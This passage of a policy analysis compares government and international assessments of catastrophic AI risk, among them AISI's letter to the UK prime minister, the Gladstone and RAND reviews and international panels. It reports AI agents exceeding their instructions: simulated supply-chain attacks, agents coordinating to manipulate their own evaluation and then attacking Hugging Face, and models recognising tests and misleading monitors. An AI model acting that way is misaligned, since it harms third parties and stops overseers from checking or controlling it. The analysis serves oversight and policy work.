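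The ministers' letter came with ordinary advice for boards to take cyber security seriously and for firms to get certified under an existing government scheme and sign up for free warnings. This advice is sensible whether the doubling time is four months or eight, but more expensive decisions, such as replacing old systems across the health service, depend much more on which figure is right.

### Tests of what a model tends to do

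A model that can break into a network may never try to unless someone asks, so testers studying loss of control also need to know what it does unprompted. In 2026, several AI systems attacked real outside targets during cybersecurity tests, although they were instructed only to complete the tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether it would do the same.

For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real computer. They also turned off the filters OpenAI uses to block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

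In 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

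AISI chose the scenarios behind the 29.2% rate because they resembled earlier incidents. Most people who use GPT-6 Astra never ask it to hack anything, so the rate in everyday use must be far lower. The comparison with older models is more reliable, but the difference has two possible explanations. GPT-6 Astra may be more inclined to break the rules, or it may be equally inclined but better at thinking of ways to do it. The distinction matters to governments because, if the cause is ability, each new model will probably break the rules more often unless developers act to prevent it.

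Attacking the wrong target is far less serious than loss of control, which would require a system to keep itself running, find computing power and avoid the engineers looking for it. A tendency to exceed instructions is one part of that scenario, and AISI has measured it in a model that OpenAI later released.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about how AI companies use AI to build AI. Downing Street published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and AISI released a longer *Technical primer* alongside it. The *Technical primer* uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" to mean the end point, at which no human needs to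 intervene. Most people use the second term more loosely.

The directors told Burnham that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The table gives the main figures as the German blog ai-monitor reports them in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Who produced it |
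|---|---|---|---|
| AI work that each researcher directs per working day | Nearly six eight-hour days | Half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
| Research tasks of several hours that agents finish without help | Nearly half | – | OpenAI |
| Share of research and development that AI leads while people supervise | 26% | Under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Speed at which models improve | About double | – | METR, from companies' internal data |
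| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test | 85% | – | AISI |

OpenAI has also put GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, the first time it has given a model that rating.

#### How strong the evidence on self-improvement is

The OpenAI figures on agent work measure effort, so an agent that works for six days on a bad idea adds six days to the total. Between the start of the year and November, agent work per researcher rose about twelvefold, while METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra work has not led to extra progress. Part of the explanation is that, according to the primer, people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Agents also compete for the same computing power.

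Finishing nearly half of the tasks also does not mean that agents can do half of a research project. If agents are good at some kinds of work and poor at others, the work they cannot do will delay the rest.

Slow progress in automating research could still end in a sudden jump in its speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Real research doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because people can move to the tasks that remain and experiments take time whoever designs them. But most of the acceleration comes at the end, so if a government waited for a tenfold speed-up before acting, nearly all the work would already be automated.

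Experts disagree about whether companies will get that far. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes where participants disagreed about how far automation could go and which assumptions divided them. According to AISI's primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The companies that supply these numbers may be tempted to exaggerate, but they also have reasons to play down anything that might bring regulation, so it is hard to tell whether the figures are too high or too low. Anthropic decides for itself when AI has "led" a piece of research. AISI could assess the figures better if it could check the underlying records, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from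 the institute.

#### The evidence on oversight

About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the readers chose at random, and 1% of the flagged transcripts (about 1,000) contained the same serious problem, they would have a 60% chance of missing it (0.99^50). They would be more likely to find it if the monitor ranked the worst transcripts first, but they would then be relying on the monitor to rank them correctly.

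When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known rule violations, but it missed 51% when it was also given that model's written reasoning. This is surprising, because more information should help a monitor. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may mislead it. The result is a problem for scalable oversight, the plan to use trusted AI to check stronger AI. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out intermediate steps, which leaves people and monitors less to read.

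The directors could also point to a real incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The incident shows more convincingly than any simulation that a leading company can fail to notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI regained control, so it was not a full loss of control.

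#### What the directors concluded

The directors wrote that, on the current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to ...". They added that they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times quotes them as expecting "potentially significant consequences for harm".

The primer argues that measuring AI's abilities, assessing its risks and developing safeguards could fall behind if automation speeds up AI development. If a thorough safety assessment takes three months and abilities double every five months, the newest model will be about 1.5 times as capable as the assessed one by the time the assessment ends. If automation halves the doubling time, it will be 2.3 times as capable, and assessors would have to work twice as fast to keep the gap at 1.5. AI can also help with safety work, so it won't necessarily fall behind, but companies gain a smaller commercial advantage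 from automating safety assessments than from automating capabilities research.

The directors wrote that capabilities "could" outrun oversight, and they may have chosen "could" because it is a weak word. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 80% can both agree with that statement, but they would want very different policies. The ai-monitor blogger goes well beyond what the directors wrote by regarding the letter as the end of a comfortable illusion of control.

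### When a model recognises a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to disguise its tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra still recognised 85% of them. One reason is that a test environment contains many small clues. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

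If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results lose much of their value. Normally, if testers run a model 1,000 times and see no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises 85% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 150 runs provide information, and the limit rises to about 2%. That difference is large for a system that companies run millions of times a day. The testers also cannot be sure which 150 runs to count, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

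A researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years takes this argument further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher predicts that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if humans could not constrain them, and that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

Some kinds of test are informative even when a model knows it is being tested. It can deliberately do badly, but it cannot fake breaking into a network, so the Zero Energy results stand however much GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed about being tested. Bad behaviour is also informative, because there is little reason to trust a model unobserved if it attacks the wrong target when it thinks someone is watching.

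Even bad results need careful interpretation, because a model might break rules in a simulation only because it believes nothing there is real. Recognizing a simulation can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehavior. A model could also mistake a real system for a simulation and attack it.

For national risk assessment, tests can warn that a model may be dangerous but are much worse at showing that it is safe. Two years earlier, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* similarly argued that risks from misuse may be easier to evaluate, while risks from misaligned systems acting on their own may prove too hard to evaluate. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had passed every test of its behaviour, AISI could not have told Burnham that the model was safe.

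### Whether the letter is a national assessment

The letter meets all four criteria for a government assessment of catastrophic AI risk. It has government backing because AISI is part of a government department, which puts AISI closer to ministers than the Norwegian Board of Technology is. Burnham also quoted the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee as the basis for his own warning. The letter is forward-looking and public. It covers the right subject, whether people can keep control of AI that improves itself, although its main term is "recursive self-improvement" rather than "superintelligence".

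But it covers only part of a risk assessment. The directors identify the hazard well, with better evidence than any of the scenario studies had, because they could use AISI's own tests and figures from inside the companies. They describe the start of the pathway, in which AI speeds up research and oversight falls behind, but say little about what happens next. The phrase "potentially significant consequences for harm" could cover anything from a series of expensive hacks to human extinction, so the register's officials could not turn it into an impact score, and they would have no likelihood score either.

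On readiness, the directors assess companies' safety techniques but not whether Britain could detect a rogue system or shut one down, which is the kind of question that planning by capability would answer. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked for something broader. Her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked ministers what assessment they had made of the Hugging Face incident and its implications for Britain's AI safety framework.

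The letter is better described as an official warning with evidence attached. At four pages, it is short enough for a prime minister to read. The government could turn it into a proper assessment without much new research by linking it to the existing British scenarios. Take-Off, for example, describes what might happen after AI overtakes human experts. AISI could then say which of its measurements would suggest that Britain was heading for that scenario, and give a probability with a wide range.

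### What the prime minister did with it

Burnham presented the findings on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion, including their uncertainty. The Prime Minister's Office press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quotes his own stronger statement that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and omits the words "highly uncertain".

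He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to pursue AI's benefits and manage its dangers. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research and the pace of progress, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

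His main proposal is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement that he hopes to reach while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
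- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Governments could require and verify the parts about disclosure and checking, but keeping AI under control depends on unfinished research. Given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques, signing the first commitment would mean little unless it obliged someone to stop when they could not meet it. Burnham has not proposed such an obligation. AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

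The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement that Britain could not enforce alone, because it includes both the United States and China. But Britain will not chair the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it will grow about fivefold by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, told The Star in May that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her awake at night.

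At home, most of the new measures concern cyber-attacks. A few days before the letter, the Department for Work and Pensions had to take services offline because of an attack that officials think was AI-assisted. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Woollacott reports that the National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

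These are reasonable responses to misuse, but they do much less about the danger described in the letter. A hospital with excellent cyber defences is safer from criminals, and perhaps from a rogue AI system, but its defences will not help anyone at an AI company notice that 1,200 agents are coordinating.

### The American centre and its independence

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has done its most visible work on Chinese AI. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, written in June before the centre was renamed, praises it for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on significant security vulnerabilities. The letter also describes the centre's experts as a trusted resource for the leading American labs.

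These comparisons can help an agency decide whether to buy a Chinese model, or help a minister judge how far ahead American companies are. They help little in judging whether people could lose control of the best American models, which is the more urgent question if those models are the most capable. A state institute can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American one. An institute's publications may therefore reflect which models were easy to get as well as what its staff think is dangerous.

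Political control is another concern. The June letter cites a news report whose headline begins "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit". In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP relied on unnamed sources and described CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

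An informal reporting line could influence which test results are published. It does not mean that anyone has changed a result, and it could even get a warning to the president faster. But an office that wants America to win the AI race might prefer to publish a finding that Chinese models are insecure and withhold a finding that an American model deceives its testers. Outsiders would see only the first report, which could be entirely accurate, and would have less reason to be reassured when CAISSI publishes nothing about a model.

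The British institute faces the same danger, although it has a better record of publishing awkward results about leading American models. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter. If he had wanted it kept private, the public might never have known that AISI's directors were worried. Publication would depend less on who is prime minister if a rule required AISI to publish its main findings within a fixed time, with secret details removed.

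### Testing in other countries

AISI's evaluation of Mythos attracted interest from abroad. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, names France, Germany and Canada as possible partners and says many countries want to learn from AISI's work. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other governments. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung calls AISI's first trends report the most robust public evidence from any government body on how quickly frontier AI is advancing, though she helps to run the institute.

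Some published tests elsewhere, such as the Chinese institute CAICT's tests of code-writing models, do not address whether a model obeys its operators.

Countries without a large institute could share the work. One might specialise in whether models can copy themselves, another in whether they can tell when they are being tested, and a third could repeat AISI's experiments. Repetition would be especially useful for results such as the 29.2% figure, which depend on how a single team wrote its scenarios. It would also give smaller governments their own evidence for the British findings before negotiating over them in the G20.

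## Reviews that governments commission from outside experts

Governments that want to learn about a danger without committing themselves can ask outside experts to review it. They hire a company or appoint a panel, and the report comes out under its authors' names with a disclaimer that the government may not agree with it. By contrast, a prime minister cannot easily disown a warning from his own officials, such as the letter that Burnham received from AISI.

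Outside reviews let officials hear conclusions that they could not easily state themselves. If the US State Department announced that American companies might lose control of their AI, journalists would immediately ask what it planned to do about those companies. If a contractor reaches the same conclusion, the department can reply that it is studying the findings. It can keep studying them indefinitely because nobody has to act on advice that the government has not adopted.

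A commissioned review is not necessarily fully independent. The government chooses the authors, sets the question, and may control who sees the findings. The authors may also have interests of their own, because people who know frontier AI well enough to review it often work for the companies that build it or for groups that campaign to restrain those companies.

### The Gladstone report for the State Department

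The US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI security, in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone's action plan appeared in March 2024, after about a year of work and conversations with some 200 people. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, these included officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies.

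Gladstone feared that thieves could steal advanced models from poorly protected American companies and use them as weapons against the United States. It also feared that the companies could lose control of their systems, with "potentially devastating consequences to global security". It thought both dangers came largely from competition. All the leading companies had publicly said they intended or expected to build human-level or superhuman AGI by the end of the decade or earlier.

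The worry about losing control of AI seemed more speculative in 2024 than it does now. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only when the victim reported the break-in.

#### Buying time

The plan began with temporary safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. The US government would use the time gained to set up basic oversight and train its own staff, then pass laws for a new regulatory agency to enforce, and finally extend the system to other countries. TIME reported that the most drastic proposal was to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps a little above what GPT-4 had needed. Equally drastic was a proposal to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with violations that could lead to prison.

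Gladstone compared these measures using what it called AI breakout timelines, or how long somebody would need to train from scratch a system as good as the best in existence. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb.

Export controls on chips delay a group less than the limit on its chips suggests, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Suppose the best model takes 10,000 chips 100 days to train, and export controls have limited a group to 1,000 chips. Using the same methods, the group would need 1,000 days, almost two and a half years longer. But if the computing power needed halves every year, the group could wait two years and then train the model in 250 days, finishing slightly sooner than if it had started at once.

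Limits on chips don't delay someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief's breakout time is only a few hours. If a company publishes the weights, everyone has that same breakout time. Gladstone therefore paired limits on chips with better security and with restrictions on publication, which many people found much harder to accept.

#### Criticism and aftermath

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The proposed ban on publishing weights alarmed people who value open models, which anyone can inspect, adapt and run. It would also have made a routine research practice a crime. A cap set a little above GPT-4 would presumably have stopped most of the leading models built since, including those that now help to discover drugs and prove theorems.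 Whether losing those models would have been justified depends on how likely the catastrophe was, which Gladstone's evidence could not settle.

According to CNN, Gladstone privately asked technical staff at AI companies how likely an AI incident was to have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, though Gladstone cautioned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but this is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. The chance of a year without one was 96% under the lowest estimate and 80% under the highest, so the outcome favours the lowest by only 1.2 to 1.

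The State Department said that Gladstone's report did not represent the government's views. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration created the licensing agency or capped the computing power that companies could use. Export controls on advanced chips already existed and continued in various forms, so they are hard to credit to Gladstone. Executive Order 14409 later specified that its voluntary framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, which is nearly the opposite of what Gladstone had asked for.

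Gladstone made its assessment easier to dismiss by attaching it to such a demanding plan. The two main warnings could be correct even if a cap on computing power was a terrible idea, but critics who disliked the cap had little reason to discuss the warnings separately. By the time the report came out, one of its three authors had left to run a political action committee on AI safety, which probably made it harder for readers to distinguish the assessment from the campaign.

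### The RAND assessment that Congress required

Congress ordered the other completed American review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the dangers that could seriously set back human civilisation over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned RAND, where Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and their colleagues published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024.

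The researchers compared six threats: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. For each one, they reviewed the research on how it could cause a global catastrophe, how likely that was, and how the risk might change over the next ten years. They expected the last four to become more dangerous, or at least to change, because people are driving them, whereas asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth than they were before the Industrial Revolution.

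The comparison is valuable because it brings AI to the attention of officials who already plan for the other five risks. But the strength of the evidence varies widely between chapters. Astronomers can use counts of large asteroids and craters to estimate that an object a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. The AI chapter describes how AI could do harm but gives no comparable frequency, because there is no similar evidence to base one on.

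RAND treats AI largely as something that makes other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also considers whether AI could destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure, or disempower humanity, the outcome that people worried about loss of control fear most. The assessment is public and forward-looking, so it passes the four tests, though as a commissioned report it has weaker backing.

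Treating AI as an amplifier of other risks makes it easy to undercount AI's contribution. If the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next decade were 2% without AI and 4% with it, AI would account for half the risk. A list sorted by type of disaster, however, would show a 4% risk of a pandemic and nothing extra under AI. An official using that list might spend the money on vaccines, which would help, but never ask whether anyone should check what a novice can learn about viruses from AI models. By contrast, the risk of a system escaping its developers would be listed under AI because it fits no other category.

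#### An assessment every ten years

Gladstone did its work under a single contract, but the Act requires a new assessment every ten years. It also required officials to write a strategy for protecting the public in such disasters and to test it in an exercise. This is much closer to how a government prepares for floods, and it does not depend on a particular minister's interest in AI.

A ten-year cycle suits asteroids but is far too slow for AI. By METR's measure, the length of software task that leading models can complete doubles every few months. If Congress wants the chapter to be useful to emergency planners, it could order a short update on AI every year and keep the ten-year cycle for the other five threats.

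### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House is now preparing a third review. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, after his new name for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other senior officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

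The task force's wider membership includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Few national risk assessments have involved such senior people. The task force has to protect the public and coordinate federal efforts so that, in Trump's words, America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Those aims can conflict. A finding that the best American models are hard to control would help protect the public but embarrass the people working to keep America in the lead.

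#### The accord

Trump announced the task force a few days after he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) counts six company signatories in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is a set of promises about how the companies will behave, not an assessment, but it affects what the government will be able to find out.

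The accord that Trump and major AI executives signed sets out four layers of control for frontier models, and its terms include internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It is voluntary for now but leaves room for federal legislation later. Trump calls it "morally binding", a phrase also used in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), which means that a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

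Companies already use internal controls, audits and board oversight for their financial accounts. Clayton knows that system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American stock markets. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors too, but the law specifies what they must disclose, and executives can go to prison for lying about it. Congress tightened those rules after the Enron scandal because voluntary good behaviour had failed. Accountants also largely agree on what sound accounts look like. An auditor certifying that an AI model was under control would have no such standard, since AISI's tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that it is absent.

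Independent audits could still give a national assessment much better evidence than published research does, if the auditors' findings reached the government. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord and could ask for the findings to be shared with the government.

#### Two reports and one deadline

The White House's AI task force officially met for the first time on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By the time the window closes, on about 12 February 2027, the task force is supposed to finish its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

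At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a separate report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members mostly come from outside the government. The council will evaluate AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and military uses), and in "model control and accountability".

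The task force has 120 days, but the science advisers have no publicly known deadline. For the task force to use their findings, the advisers will need to deliver them by about mid-January, which gives them three months for a subject on which Gladstone spent a year. They could manage this by drawing on existing work, including RAND's. If they take longer, the task force will have to decide what the government is responsible for before the advisers have reported how large the risks are.

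If "model control and accountability" is read broadly, the advisers would examine whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. But "control" could also refer to who may buy a model or send it abroad, and "accountability" to who pays when one causes damage. A report on those subjects could leave out loss of control entirely. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This is a hopeful sign, because it means the task force's leaders have at least thought about models that do things they should not. Michael is also to build a system for companies to report incidents.

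Cybersecurity and biosecurity are mostly about misuse, which officials understand better than the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither subject requires a view on whether superintelligence is coming, so the advisers could easily write solid chapters on these two and a vague third one.

#### Who would write it and who would read it

Presidents have often appointed technology executives to the council, such as Eric Schmidt of Google under Barack Obama. They understand the industry, and some can find out things that an academic cannot. But if an AI company's chief executive or a large investor helps to judge whether the government needs to worry about AI companies, readers will reasonably discount a reassuring answer, and should give more weight to an alarming one because it would go against that member's interests.

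The public is more likely to see the council's report than the task force's. Federal law generally lets the public inspect the work of outside advisory committees, with exceptions such as classified material. The task force consists of officials under the head of American intelligence, who could keep any or all of their report secret.

According to a White House account of the October meeting, which Bloomberg reported and Stan repeats, participants did not discuss new laws or rules. That need not weaken the advisers' report, because an assessment can be sound even if no legislation follows. But the advisers can infer something from it about what their client would like to hear. They could protect themselves by separating the evidence from any recommendations, so that an official who rejects the recommendations still has to deal with the evidence.

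### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also commission a review together. World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared body of evidence on AI, and Bengio and colleagues have since written two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Just over 30 of them were on the writing team, and most of the others were advisers or reviewers.

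The 30-odd countries and organisations that nominated members of the advisory panel include China, the European Union and the UN. The published list does not include Norway or the United States, where most of the companies that the report is about are based.

Drafts went first to outside specialists, then to the panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supplied reviewers. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the text. In contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, so climate negotiators find it hard to disown a sentence their own delegation accepted. No government has approved any of the AI report's text, so each can quote it when convenient and ignore it otherwise.

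Because the text does not need line-by-line approval, the writers can also disagree. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that superintelligence could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the two sceptics whom the Norwegian Board of Technology cited. The other, Sayash Kapoor, was in the writing group. A text that all of them could work on is unlikely to exaggerate or dismiss the risks, though it may hedge where a single author would take a firm position.

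#### Its treatment of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They give loss of control its own section, where they report expert views of its likelihood ranging from implausible to likely without choosing between them.

In February they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. No later event has shown this to be wrong. But a system would also need some tendency to evade its operators and an opportunity to do so. The July incident at OpenAI suggests that both are more common than a reader of the February text might have assumed.

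Some of the evidence in the international report was out of date when it was published. Bengio and colleagues write that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's figure for the same month was 12 hours. Much of the difference arises because METR counted tasks that models complete half the time, while the international report counted tasks that they complete reliably. But the report also goes through several rounds of review, and it cannot include models released during that time. The team has published shorter updates between editions to reduce the problem.

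#### No policy advice

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still endorse its evidence. Critics also can't dismiss its science by attacking its policy proposals, as they did with the Gladstone report. But it doesn't help a minister decide whether to act now on limited evidence or wait for more, a choice the report calls the "evidence dilemma".

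Evidence can be hard to separate from advice. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such efforts remain voluntary. A minister could take this as progress or as a reason to legislate. A review could help by reporting how often the companies have kept to their frameworks when doing so delayed a profitable release, and it could do this without recommending a policy.

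### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second joint body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from different regions, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel must produce an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it, and it covers only non-military uses of AI. It released its first output, a preliminary report, in July.

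The panel found that AI is advancing faster than scientists can understand it or governments can adapt, and that there are not yet sufficient guarantees against serious harm. It cited evidence that some advanced systems behave deceptively. It also warned that AI could be misused for fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats, and that people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. Política Argentina's *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish-language news story on the findings, adds that the panel credits AI with speeding up medical research and with expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science.

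The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, which is a three- to eightfold increase over a year. By the time each new annual report came out, a government relying on the previous one would therefore be reading about systems several times less capable than those its citizens were using.

The panel says that many countries lack the technical skill to evaluate or supervise the most advanced systems, and so depend on technology they cannot fully understand. This is its most useful finding for national assessments, because those countries are the most likely to need help writing one. A small team that visited ministries and worked through the assessment with them might supply the missing skills, which a warning from 40 experts does not.

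#### How much agreement between the reports is worth

The UN panel found insufficient guarantees that AI will not cause serious harm. AISI's directors told Burnham much the same about safety methods, and a World Internet Conference publication written in Beijing makes a similar point about superintelligence. These assessments may not be independent of one another.

Some of the same people and organisations work on several of these reviews. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. AISI staff helped to run the secretariat for Bengio's report, and one of its writers works for Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the leaders of the World Internet Conference's report, informally reviewed Bengio's. Frontier AI safety is a small field, and the people in it read the same papers. The reports' agreement is therefore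 good evidence that specialists across several political systems share a view, but weaker evidence that the view is correct, because a mistake in those papers would appear in every report.

### What a joint review cannot tell one country

A joint review has to be true for every country it covers, so it leaves out what differs between them. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The same faulty model could therefore disrupt ordinary life in one place and go almost unnoticed in another, and a single global figure would not describe either place.

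Ireland and Rwanda both nominated members of the advisory panel, and the international report has the same text for both, but their officials would need different information. Data centres use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity, so if a rogue model copied itself onto rented servers, some of those servers might well be in Ireland. Irish officials would need to know whether they could lawfully order a data centre to disconnect a customer, how quickly, and which hospitals and banks would go offline as a result. Rwanda would be more likely to suffer the effects of a system running in another country. Its officials would need to know which public services depend on foreign AI, how long those services could run without it, and whom to contact abroad.

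General findings can become national questions fairly easily:

| Finding in the joint reviews | What a country has to find out for itself | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks | How long hospitals and water companies could work without their computers | The operators and the national cyber agency |
| Developers could not rule out that some models help novices make biological weapons | Whether firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and how many weeks of protective equipment are in store | The health ministry |
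| Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested | Which public services run on AI whose behaviour only its developer has checked | Government buyers |
| People could lose control of AI systems | Who has the legal power to shut down servers, and who decides at three in the morning | The interior ministry and its lawyers |

Most of the questions in the middle column do not require expertise in AI. A ministry could collect the answers in a few months, and many would be useful in an ordinary cyberattack or power cut. The joint reviews save each country the harder work of establishing what AI can do, which requires scarce specialists. A government that relies only on these reviews still lacks the answers that only it can collect.

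Joint reviews also rest mainly on published research. Bengio and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of existing research, so, like the Norwegian study, it cannot account for models that companies have kept private. A national government can sometimes learn more because it has intelligence agencies and powers to demand information, and a few governments have testers with access to models before release. A government that relies on a joint panel's assessment instead of making its own gives up those advantages.

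A joint panel also could not easily publish such details if it had them. A list of the water companies that would fail first in an AI-assisted attack would help an attacker as well as a national planner, and no government would give it to a committee with nominees from 30 countries and organisations, including its rivals. Governments will probably always have to assess these specifics themselves and keep some of the findings secret. They could still publish information that would not help an attacker, such as whether they have named a lead department for an AI emergency and whether anyone has the power to switch a system off.

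## What governments can see of unreleased AI systems

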